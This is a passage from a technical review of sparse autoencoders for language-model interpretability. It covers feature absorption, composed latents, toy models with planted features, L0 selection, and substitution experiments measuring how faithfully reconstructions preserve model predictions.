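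The most radical of these proposals, which Apollo was already working on, is to split a network's weights into simple pieces that each perform one operation. The features are then the directions that each piece reads and writes. In Bushnaq's example with 1,000 animals, this would find the elephant direction from the circuits that use it and the furriness direction from the circuits that use that, even though the two kinds of feature can't share a dictionary. Working with weights also avoids the problem of too many directions in too little space, because a network can store more features than its activations have dimensions, but it can't perform more independent operations than it has weights.

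Weights have drawbacks too. They are harder to search because there are far more of them than there are numbers in an activation. A commenter also pointed out that researchers can't tell from the weights alone what a network is about. Two classifiers could have identical weights, yet one could be harmless and the other dangerous, depending on what each has to distinguish. To judge safety, researchers would have to look at what the network does on actual data, which means studying activations. This limits how far weights can replace activations, but it isn't an objection to using both.

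Progress has been real but slow. In the discussion of the January post, someone with experience of the weight project described its training as painful and very sensitive to settings. Apollo's team released its first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, the same month and tested it on toy networks whose workings they already knew. It needed too much compute and was too sensitive to settings to be practical for anything much bigger. In June 2025, Bushnaq and two colleagues followed it with stochastic parameter decomposition, which needed less compute and was more robust, and applied it to slightly larger models. SAEs had known conceptual problems, but by then they had been running on commercial language models for more than a year, and parameter decomposition was still a long way from that scale.

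### How much a thought experiment can settle

Chughtai and Bushnaq's examples are networks that could exist. The four-neuron version of x² shows that activations can fail to determine what a network computes, but not how often this happens in a language model or how badly it misleads people when it does. When a reader commented that the post contained no knockdown argument, Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed and said this was why its title included "may be". The same reader described a range of possibilities, from one where sensible assumptions such as sparsity get researchers most of the way to the model's features, and only odd cases require a look at later layers, to one where any decomposition of a single layer is actively misleading. The examples are compatible with anything in this range.

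Enumerative safety, the claim that a model is safe because its catalogue of latents contains nothing dangerous, requires showing that the model couldn't pursue a goal tacitly and that the latents are the units its computation uses. Even the possibility that one of these conditions fails weakens the claim. Similarly, Smith thinks explicit representations may work perfectly well for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but he objects to drawing guarantees from them.

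The more modest hope, that SAEs will suggest things worth investigating, depends on how often latents reflect only the data. A researcher who follows up a hundred latents can tolerate ten of this kind, but probably not ninety. Counting them requires a network whose real features are already known, and the easiest way to get one is to build it.

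## Toy models in which the right answer is known

Nobody can check an SAE trained on a language model against the model's true features, because nobody knows what all of those features are. Experimenters therefore create artificial activations from features they define themselves. They choose some directions, decide how often each one is active and which ones occur together, and add up the active directions. Then they train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the chosen directions. Most of these experiments don't involve a network, since a few lines of code can generate the activations.

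The procedure builds in nearly all the assumptions behind SAEs that Smith, Chughtai and Bushnaq disputed. Every planted feature is a single direction, every activation is a sum of a few of them, and the right answer is the set of features the experimenter planted. An SAE that fails under these conditions has failed at the task it was designed for.

### Why sparsity can favour combinations

In February 2024, Demian Till prompted several of these experiments by arguing in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the L1 penalty can lead an SAE to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

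Suppose that features A and B are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that they are often active together at strength 1. The activation is then A + B. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs this using both latents at strength 1, so the sum of strengths (the L1) is 2 and the L0 is also 2. A single composed latent, pointing halfway between A and B, can also reconstruct it. A + B has length √2 by Pythagoras' theorem, so this latent needs a strength of about 1.41, and the L0 is 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the composed latent gives a lower training loss.

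This works only if the latents for A and B stay silent when both features are present. A reader asked how an encoder could manage that, and another commenter had already posted an example. If a and b are the strengths of the two features, each either 0 or 1, the three latents are:

A without B: ReLU(a − b)

B without A: ReLU(b − a)

A with B: ReLU(a + b − 1)

Exactly one of the latents fires whenever either feature is present. Someone who read the texts that activate the third latent would probably find a sensible description for it, but could not tell that it stood for a combination of the two features.

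The composed latent also uses capacity that could have gone to another feature. Till's example includes a rarer feature, C, and an SAE with only three latents. If two latents represent A and B individually and the third represents the pair, no latent is left for C. With the penalty coefficient λ at 0.2, and ignoring shrinkage, the composed latent lowers the loss by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12, each time A and B occur together. Missing C adds 1 to the squared error but avoids a penalty of 0.2, so it raises the loss by 0.8 each time C occurs. The SAE therefore has a lower loss without C if the pair is more than about seven times as common as C.

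A wider SAE would have room for C, but Till doubted that width would solve the problem. A and B may occur in varying proportions, and the SAE could use its extra latents for mixtures such as "mostly A with some B". A smaller λ would reduce the pressure to combine features, but it would also reduce the pressure for sparsity that separates them. He saw no reason to expect that any value of λ would be a good compromise.

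Till thought this explained why wider SAEs split latents. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose in an SAE with 512 latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the finer latents were closer to the model's own features. Till thought the model might instead have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and the wider SAE had room for more combinations of them. One reader replied that splitting too much is better than splitting too little, because researchers can still trace circuits through features that an SAE has split. Till largely agreed, but this doesn't help with rare features that the SAE misses.

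He proposed an extra penalty on latents with similar directions. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The composed latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both A and B, so the penalty would discourage it. A commenter tried this on a one-layer language model with an SAE of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and the L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. This suggests that more nearly perpendicular directions can describe the activations almost as well, but it doesn't show that they are closer to the model's features.

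Another commenter found that the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 had much closer neighbours than random directions would. Composed latents would produce this pattern, but so would a model that represents related things with similar directions.

### Two colours and two shapes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, published three weeks after Till's post, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in about the simplest setting possible. They based their data on an example of Olah's, in which every input has one colour and one shape. They used two colours and two shapes, which gives four features and four equally common combinations. A tiny network first compresses the four features into two dimensions, storing the colours as opposite directions on one axis and the shapes as opposite directions on the other. If red points east, blue west, square north and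 circle south, the activation for a red square lies to the north-east.

The team trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations, with five runs at each setting, and varied the learning rate and the penalty coefficient, each over a hundredfold range. Most of the latents pointed along the diagonals, so they represented combinations such as "red square". In the main example, where an input's colour and shape always had equal strength, only one run in five found a single planted direction. When the team let the two strengths vary independently, they were surprised to find that the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly at almost every setting.

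Till's penalty on similarity did not help. The four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four compass points, so the penalty is the same for both sets. In a version that penalised the absolute value of each cosine, some runs ended with two latents pointing the same way. Each duplicate has a cosine of 1 with the other and 0 with the remaining two latents. To reach the unused direction, one of them would have to pass through a point where all three cosines have size 0.71, which raises the total from 1 to 2.1, and the penalty prevents this. Anders and colleagues warned against concluding too much from such a small case, since the penalty might still work in larger ones.

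Readers questioned whether the SAEs had failed. One pointed out that an SAE is trained only on the activations, which contain no record of the directions used to generate them. Features along the diagonals could have produced the same data. The SAEs had found four directions that fully described the data, and the reader called that a success. Another reader thought the case was even stronger, because the data in both versions vary most along the diagonals. When colour and shape have equal strength, every activation lies exactly on a diagonal. Anders replied that people want SAEs to find the underlying features, and that in a language model it would be much harder to work back from the combinations to those features.

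The team anticipated part of this objection and also tested data in which 75% of the samples contained just one feature, so most activations lay on the planted axes. The SAEs found the planted directions more often on this data, but still not reliably.

Till's argument doesn't predict this result. With every strength at 1, the planted directions need an average L1 of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The diagonals need 1.41 on every sample, because a feature on its own takes two latents at 0.71 each. The planted directions therefore have the lower loss, and an SAE that ends up on the diagonals hasn't minimised it. Till noticed that few of the SAEs in the original experiment came close to the lowest possible loss. He suspected that with so few dimensions they were getting stuck in local minima. Anders reported early signs that this happened less with larger dictionaries.

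### When separate latents do better

Anders and colleagues also expected the problem to shrink with more features. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 features, so each combination is much rarer than its parts. A reader mentioned that Sharkey and others had run a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions, and had reconstructed the data perfectly in some settings.

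The number of features active at once also matters. Suppose an input contains k colours and k shapes, and a latent like "red square" fires whenever both its parts are present. The composed latents then have an L0 of k², compared with 2k for separate latents. Composed latents have the lower L0 when k is 1 (1 against 2), the two are equal when k is 2 (both 4), and separate latents have the lower L0 when k is 3 (6 against 9). A well-tuned SAE that minimises L0 should therefore learn the separate features once k exceeds 2.

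The L1 penalty is less helpful here. With three colours and three shapes active, nine composed latents at a strength of 0.47 each reconstruct the input perfectly with an L1 of 4.2, against 6 for separate latents. But that strength is right only when exactly three of each are active, and the encoder would have to weaken every latent whenever more features were active. A dictionary of combinations also has to be wider, with 81 latents instead of 18 for nine colours and nine shapes.

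Till's argument is therefore strongest for groups of mutually exclusive features. A token is only one word, and its context is usually only one kind of text, so we would expect an SAE to learn combinations such as "the" in mathematical prose. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection applies even where separate latents are sparser, since the model itself may use the combinations.

### Absorption

Some features never occur without another. The word "short" starts with S, for example, but most words that start with S are not "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call the broader feature the parent and the narrower one the child. An SAE trained on such a pair tends to learn a "starts with S" latent that fires on other words beginning with S but not on "short". The latent for "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction instead. The paper calls this "feature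 absorption".

Their proof that absorption lowers the loss uses a number δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption. P and C are the perpendicular directions of the parent and the child, each of length 1, and p and c are their strengths in the activation. The two latents are:

parent latent: strength ReLU(p − δc), direction P

child latent: strength ReLU(c), direction C + δP

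If only the parent is present, the parent latent fires at 1 and the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is then (1 − δ)P + C + δP, which equals P + C for any δ. The strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as absorption increases and is lowest at δ = 1, when the parent latent does not fire.

The proof doesn't account for the child latent's direction getting longer. If we multiply each strength by the length of its direction, as Templeton and colleagues did, the sparsity penalty with complete absorption is 1.41 instead of 1. This is still less than the penalty of 2 without absorption, and the reduction is the same as in Till's example. Unlike in Till's example, the SAE doesn't need an extra latent for the combination, because the child never occurs alone and its own latent can be used instead.

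Chanin and colleagues then checked that training actually produces absorption. They built toy data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE showed complete absorption between those two and still recovered the others. It did so even though the incentive was small, since absorption reduces the pair's average L1 only from 0.30 to 0.27 when each activation is weighted by the length of its latent's direction.

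Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied a little. The parent latent fired at only 0.22 with both features at full strength, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also occurred when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. In toy models that Chanin posted on LessWrong in October 2024, a higher L1 penalty made the absorption complete in this case too. Absorption also occurred in the paper's toy experiments with TopK SAEs, so dropping the L1 penalty doesn't avoid the problem.

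Absorption is hard to notice because the parent latent looks right on every text where it fires. To find the exceptions, a researcher has to know what the latent should detect and look for texts where it should fire but doesn't. If a latent seems to track deception, the texts it misses could be the ones that matter most. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models.

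Too strong a penalty can also remove the specific latents and leave only the general one. Zhang (2026) uses the word "absorption" for this too in *HiPACE*, and calculates when it happens under a penalty of λ per active latent. Suppose that apple, banana and pear each consist of a shared fruit direction plus their own part of length α. If k of them are active, using one fruit latent for all of them incurs a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of kα². Using k specific latents incurs a penalty of kλ and leaves no error. The single latent has the lower total loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). With α at 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.375 for three, so a weaker penalty is enough to remove the specific latents when more fruits are active.

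### Tied weights

Complete absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. The parent latent's encoder subtracts the child, but its decoder direction is still the pure parent. In his October post, Chanin therefore tied the weights, which means every latent used the same direction in its encoder and decoder. Some early SAEs had tied weights before Anthropic stopped using them. Tying removed absorption entirely in the toy model with four features. It also did so when he represented ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

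The fix did not work in a language model. *Broken Latents* (chanind and Till, 2024) reports that tied SAEs trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something like it. Chanin, who posts on LessWrong as chanind, and Till then returned to toy models to find out why, this time using SAEs with too many or too few latents.

Given eight latents for four independent features, an SAE with tied weights learned the four features and left its other latents unused. An ordinary SAE learned a composed latent for two of the features and a duplicate latent for another. Till had predicted that spare capacity would be used this way, and it was, even though the features occurred together only by chance.

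The tied SAE mixed related features together when it had too few latents. With twenty independent features and five latents, it learned the five features that would otherwise have contributed most to the reconstruction error. Then chanind and Till made another feature the parent of two of those five. The SAE had no latent for the parent, so it mixed some of the parent into each child's latent. It also gave each of these latents a negative amount of the other child, probably to avoid counting the parent twice when both children were active. The resulting latents were all perpendicular, so Till's original penalty would have changed nothing.

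Gemma probably has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents, which could explain why tying the weights failed there. A penalty on weak activations also fixed the toy case, but in one test it made the SAE ignore the most important feature, and the two authors struggled to get it to work on real models. *Broken Latents* also shows that an SAE with just one latent mixes the child features into the parent. This could be a problem for Matryoshka SAEs, a later design that relies on narrow SAEs to learn general features cleanly.

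### How many latents should be active

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, but the reconstruction error can also make an SAE mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when the L0 is too low. Researchers had usually treated L0 as a matter of preference, a trade-off between fewer active latents and better reconstruction.

In their smallest example, five features are each active on 40% of samples, so on average two are active per sample. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovers all five exactly. The researchers then started an SAE at this correct solution but lowered its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from the solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the fifth. When the fifth feature instead tended to be absent when the others were active, they picked up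 a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

Mixing features can reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose that feature A is active, feature B accompanies it 60% of the time, and the SAE may use only one latent. If the latent represents only A, the average squared error is 0.6. If its direction is A + 0.6B, the error is 0.4² = 0.16 when B is present and 0.6² = 0.36 when it isn't, for an average of 0.24. The error is lower because the mixture includes B's average contribution when A is active, which the SAE can't represent with a separate latent.

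Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger toy model has 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The SAE recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18 it mixed some features but still learned many correctly, and at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture. They also built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, higher than the 2.73 of the trained SAE, which had the wrong latents.

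This undermines the standard way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction against L0. A training method that found a model's true features could look worse on such a plot than one that found mixtures. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post, makes the same point. An earlier post from July 2025, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, had presented the basic result, and a reply in its discussion drew a parallel with width. An SAE that is too wide may learn "red triangle" in addition to "red" and "triangle", so excess width leads to bad latents, as excess L0 does.

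Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure: how much activations overlap with the directions of latents that should be inactive. This overlap should be small when each latent represents a single feature, because a latent that mixes features will overlap with many activations. In the toy model, the overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents also worked best at around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

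The agreement between the two measures makes this plausible, but the evidence comes from two small models. There may also be no single correct L0. In one Gemma layer, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others worse. A JumpReLU SAE, which has a separate threshold for each latent, degraded less at a high L0 than an SAE that applied a single rule to all latents.

### From planted features to a language model's features

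Toy models can show that a failure is possible and why it happens, but they can't show how common it is in a language model. How common it is depends on how many features the model has, how often they occur together and how much their strengths vary, and in a toy model the experimenter chooses all of these.

Even among toy models, the results depend heavily on such choices. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, SAEs generally learned the planted features in favourable conditions and failed in specific ways when the features formed a hierarchy. It lists several possible reasons why its own results differ: about eight features were active at once, more than in many earlier toy models; the SAEs were the basic L1 type, without later improvements; and a latent counted as correct only if its cosine similarity with a planted feature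 was at least 0.95.

Researchers have since built much larger toy models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations and scores how well an SAE recovers the directions planted in them. Its standard model has 16,384 features, with hierarchies, correlations and superposition. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to test whether popular SAE quality scores reflect how well an SAE recovers the true features, which nobody can check on a real model. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the SAE designs tested reconstructed synthetic data fairly well but recovered almost none of its features.

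Toy models of this kind, whatever their size, are built on the assumption that activations are sums of separate feature directions. A language model might instead store "short" as a single direction that already includes starting with S. The latent that looks like a product of absorption would then be the correct one, and the diagnosis based on the toy model would be wrong. Finding out how the language model stores "short" requires experiments on the language model itself.

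Absorption is nevertheless a good example of what toy models can contribute. Chanin and colleagues first noticed it in SAEs trained on Gemma, then used a toy model to give a convincing explanation. Tied weights, by contrast, first succeeded in a toy model and then proved disappointing in Gemma. Researchers can also test an SAE without knowing the true features, by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the language model's predictions change.

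## Substitution experiments: are the reconstructions faithful?

A substitution experiment replaces the activation at some layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and the remaining layers compute the model's predictions from it. If the SAE has captured everything the model uses at that layer, the predictions should hardly change. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) calls the rise in loss caused by the substitution a key metric for SAEs.

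The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. Another measure, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities of every possible next token before and after the replacement. Suppose the original model gives "go", "walk" and "run" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the modified model gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. If the next token is "go", the loss hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is 0.04.

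### Worse than random errors

SAE training penalizes all reconstruction errors of the same size equally. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (March 2024) tested whether errors of the same size also affect GPT-2 small's predictions equally. He used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the model's residual stream, each with 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and ran 2 million tokens through the model in sequences of 128. For each activation, he measured its distance from the SAE's reconstruction and picked a random point at the same distance from the activation. If distance were a good guide to faithfulness, replacing the activation with either point should change the predictions about equally.

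The SAE's reconstructions did much more damage than the random points. Their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, with a similar gap in how much the loss rose. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, because an attention output is one layer's contribution, while the residual stream contains the contributions of all the layers so far.

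He had replaced the activations of every token, so the SAE's errors might have compounded across tokens in a way the random errors did not. To check, he replaced only the activation at position 32 of each sequence. Both kinds of error then did less damage, but the SAE's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice that of the random error. This gap came from the direction of the SAE's error rather than from shrinkage. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely affected the predictions, and stretching the reconstruction to the original length slightly increased its KL divergence.

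One reader repeated the comparison on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and of a small Pythia model, matching the angle of the errors instead of their distance. The result differed for the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, where random changes disturbed the predictions very strongly. The reader suggested that SAE errors might be less disruptive than random ones when the reconstruction is poor and more disruptive when it is good, which is the case people care about more.

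Gurnee wasn't sure what caused the gap, and one commenter thought it might be evidence in favour of SAEs. A model that stores features in overlapping directions has to tolerate some interference, perhaps by treating weak signals as zero. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random vector typically changes the signal along any given direction by only about 4% of the vector's length. An error of the same size concentrated on a few real features changes their signals far more. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would therefore do more damage than random noise. Gurnee found the argument sensible but thought that, if it were right, the difference would be consistent. When he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many were about as harmful as the average random point, and many others were far worse.

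Another reader asked whether the SAEs were missing some features, and Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. For example, a token's position takes up about 20 dimensions in GPT-2, so an SAE would need about 20 active latents to represent it. The sparsity penalty discourages that. The measurement is therefore consistent with SAEs having found the right directions or having missed important ones.

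### A fairer baseline

Gurnee also doubted that his random baseline was a fair comparison. If a model used only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in dimensions the model ignores. An SAE's error would mostly lie in the dimensions that vary in real activations, so it would do more damage even if nothing were wrong with the SAE.

Later work on GPT-2 supports this suspicion. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real activations towards random ones and found that the predictions barely changed for roughly the first 40 degrees, a region they call a plateau. When they started from artificial activations, the predictions changed almost immediately. They also found that predictions changed sooner when they moved a real activation towards another real one than towards a random one, but Heimersheim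 later lost some confidence in this last result because of a flaw in the comparison.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) explain in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that moving from one activation towards another adds the new activation and subtracts the old one, and the flaw is that the subtraction alone weakens every active feature. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations as their new random direction. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is a mixture of real features, so it stays within the part of the space that the model uses.

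Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed his result for his own baseline. Against the new baseline, most of the gap disappeared. The SAE's KL divergence was nearly the same as the baseline's at layer 6, but at other layers it was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and they could not explain the variation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites this as showing that the effect disappears, a somewhat stronger conclusion than Lee and Heimersheim's.

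SAE errors look less strange against the new baseline, but they are no smaller. They disturb GPT-2 about as much as an equally large mixture of its own features would, which suggests that the part of the activation an SAE leaves out resembles what the model uses rather than noise it ignores.

Plateaus offer another way to test SAEs. If an activation were just a collection of latents, researchers could assemble a synthetic one that affects the model as a real one does. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that simple collections fail this test. Matching the latents' statistics and the angles between them made the synthetic activations behave more like real ones, but they still lacked the plateaus.

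### How much worse does the model get?

A comparison with random errors doesn't reveal whether the damage is large or small in absolute terms. Many papers report it as "loss recovered", a score on which the unmodified model gets 100% and a model with the layer's activation wiped out gets 0%. Forum critics thought this score made SAEs look much better than they were. In one commenter's example, wiping out the residual stream gives a loss of 13, the original model has a loss of 2, and the model with the SAE has a loss of 3. The score is then

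(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%

although the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 14% to 5%. The score is high because wiping out the residual stream leaves a model that can only guess, and almost anything is a big improvement on that. Bricken and colleagues' scores for their one-layer model are of the same type, but they wiped out only one block of neurons, which is a less extreme comparison.

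The critic who started this discussion preferred to measure the damage by how much computing power it would take to train an equally good model. By this measure, a model with a single SAE inserted usually performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computing power. The best result the critic knew of was 10%, for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. These figures are rough because they depend on extrapolating how loss falls with computing power, and most papers didn't give enough information to calculate them. Other researchers in the thread agreed with the general point. One said that "loss recovered" gives misleadingly large numbers, and another said that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss to computing power.

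A similar dispute followed a post about SAEs for GPT-2 small, which described its reconstructions as "pretty good". The model's loss was about 3.3, and it stayed below 3.6 with a reconstruction in place. A reader objected that a rise of 0.3 is about the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The reader added that this rise came from inserting just one SAE, and that the damage from several might add up, perhaps faster than linearly. The reply accepted most of this but noted that the two model families use different data and tokens, so their losses aren't directly comparable. It proposed changing the claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results", and compared the problem to DNA sequencing, where one or two wrong letters in a gene can kill the bacterium that receives it.

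Another participant asked why the loss should matter so much, since someone who wants to explain one narrow task, or to use latents for monitoring or steering, doesn't need an SAE that can stand in for the model on all text. The critic answered that good reconstruction on a narrow enough set of texts is worthless as evidence. On a single token, for instance, one could call the whole activation "the feature", reconstruct it perfectly and learn nothing. The critic added that a model presumably handles its many tasks with a smaller set of general algorithms, so explanations that work only task by task have probably missed them and may fail on a new kind of behaviour such as deception. The other participant doubted this, saying that a large model may be a huge collection of rules of thumb and that some explanations of narrow tasks had correctly predicted what the model would do on examples designed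 to fool it.

Neither side could prove the other wrong. But the critic's demand seems right for enumerative safety, which needs the SAE to account for all the model's behaviour. It seems excessive for someone using the SAE to find hypotheses, because they can test each one separately.

The gap in recent SAEs is smaller than 0.3 but still easy to measure. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) inserted an ordinary TopK SAE with 64 active latents into Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and the loss rose by 0.10, which makes the correct token about 10% less probable. Their own design lowered the loss to 0.20 below that of the unmodified model. That figure isn't comparable with those of other SAEs, because the design uses the true next token to choose which layer to reconstruct for each token, and the choice may reveal information about that next token.

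In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once. In their best result, with 320 latents active in each layer, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.40. The conditions were favourable because each SAE received the model's original activation, not one already altered by earlier replacements. Their method predicts each layer's activation from an earlier layer and trains the SAE only on what the prediction misses. It reconstructed the activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs did at every sparsity level, yet it preserved the model's predictions better under these conditions. This supports Gurnee's main claim that a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful reconstruction.

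The experiment also found that, for ordinary SAEs, replacing all four layers at once did much less damage than the four separate replacements added together, perhaps because one replacement destroys some of what the next would have destroyed. This is some evidence against the fear that damage from several SAEs would grow faster than linearly.

### Training on the model's output

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to what the model uses, one remedy is to train the SAE end to end. Braun, Taylor and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), two months after Gurnee's post. Their method keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains the SAE to minimise the KL divergence from the model's original predictions plus the usual L1 penalty. It doesn't require the SAE to reproduce the activation.

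A risk with this method is that the SAE might find a different route through the later layers to the same predictions. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an extra penalty for changing the activations in later layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the loss by similar amounts:

| What training tries to match | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
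|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

By this measure, more than half of the active latents in ordinary SAEs represent things that matter little for the predictions. The end-to-end latents were no harder to interpret by automated scores, but training them took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

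The SAE that matched only the predictions did reach them by a different route, producing very different activations in the later layers. When the team retrained it from another random starting point, it learned quite different latents, so many unrelated dictionaries can evidently lead to the same predictions. The version with the extra penalty stayed much closer to the original activations and learned similar latents each time.

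The team anticipated the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and replied that an explanation which accounts for more of a network's performance is a better one. Lee and Heimersheim found some reason to doubt this. They expected end-to-end latents to influence GPT-2's predictions more than ordinary latents, since training had selected them for it, but found no advantage. When they extended the end-to-end SAEs' errors in the same direction, the predictions hardly changed at first and then changed sharply. In the forum version of their paper, they suspected that the SAE trained only on predictions was exploiting regions that real activations don't normally reach. They did not know how far this applied to the SAE trained with the extra penalty.

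Karvonen found that SAEs can get most of the benefit of end-to-end training from a short stretch at the end of an ordinary run. He trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model in the ordinary way, then switched to training on both reconstruction and predictions for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss and matched or beat full end-to-end training for most sparsity levels.

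Other small corrections, such as adding a simple linear adjustment after the SAE, also reduced the loss, but combining them with the extra training helped very little. Karvonen concludes that they all fix the same error, and that it is easy to correct. This is encouraging for part of the gap, but it also means that a minor adjustment can greatly reduce the loss without changing what the SAE has learned. Scores on other tests were mixed. After the extra training, basic ReLU SAEs were better at isolating some concepts but worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier.

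### What the errors contain

Engels and colleagues examined the SAE's error, the activation minus its reconstruction, which they call dark matter. They calculated it on about 247,000 tokens, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the error from the activation, using 150,000 of the tokens, and tested it on the rest.

They had expected the errors to be much less predictable. The formula accounted for about half of the error vector, and a similar formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in its length. But individual SAEs ranged from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the length. Wide SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones.

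Missing features would produce predictable errors. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, its error on every token includes that feature at its current strength, which can be predicted linearly from the activation. The predictable part of the error shrank as SAEs got wider and learned more features. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers for a given L0, though it shrank a little in some other layers. If the middle-layer trend continues, making SAEs wider will never remove the unpredictable error there.

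The researchers trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its input unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. This fits the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a better SAE could still learn. Using a more powerful method to choose the latents' strengths barely reduced the unpredictable part. This part still affects the language model's output, since each part of the error increased the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

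*Dark Matter* measures SAE errors over all kinds of text. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, studies what the errors do when Gemma 2 2B chooses the verb in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate go". The verb has to agree with "girls", not "assistants". Researchers had already traced this computation as a circuit of SAE latents, and had included the error at each layer as an extra component that nobody could interpret.

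The team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word before the verb with their average values in all but the last two layers. On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component replaced by its average scores 0, performance fell to 0.13. Restoring the correct strengths of 25 important latents in layers 18 and 19 raised the score to around 0.8. Something in the earlier errors therefore seems necessary to compute those latents.

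The simplest explanation is that the errors contain features for which the SAEs have no latents. The team found this odd, since about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. They thought it more likely that the model builds up some features gradually over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer can't detect the unfinished stages. A commenter suggested instead that removing the errors gives the later layers unnatural inputs and disrupts them. One of the researchers replied that inserting the errors from a sentence with a singular subject pushes the model towards the singular verb. The errors must therefore contain some information about the sentence, though the commenter pointed out that both explanations could be partly true.

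These results are preliminary and concern a single grammatical task. They also depend on a score that is sensitive to the choice of sentences. A circuit of about 1,000 components scored 0.83 on all the sentences, but 0.53 on the third of them on which the model was confident. It worked well on about half of those and failed almost completely on the rest. Still, the example is a problem for anyone who wants to check a model by going through its latents, because the model does an essential part of this task using something other than them.

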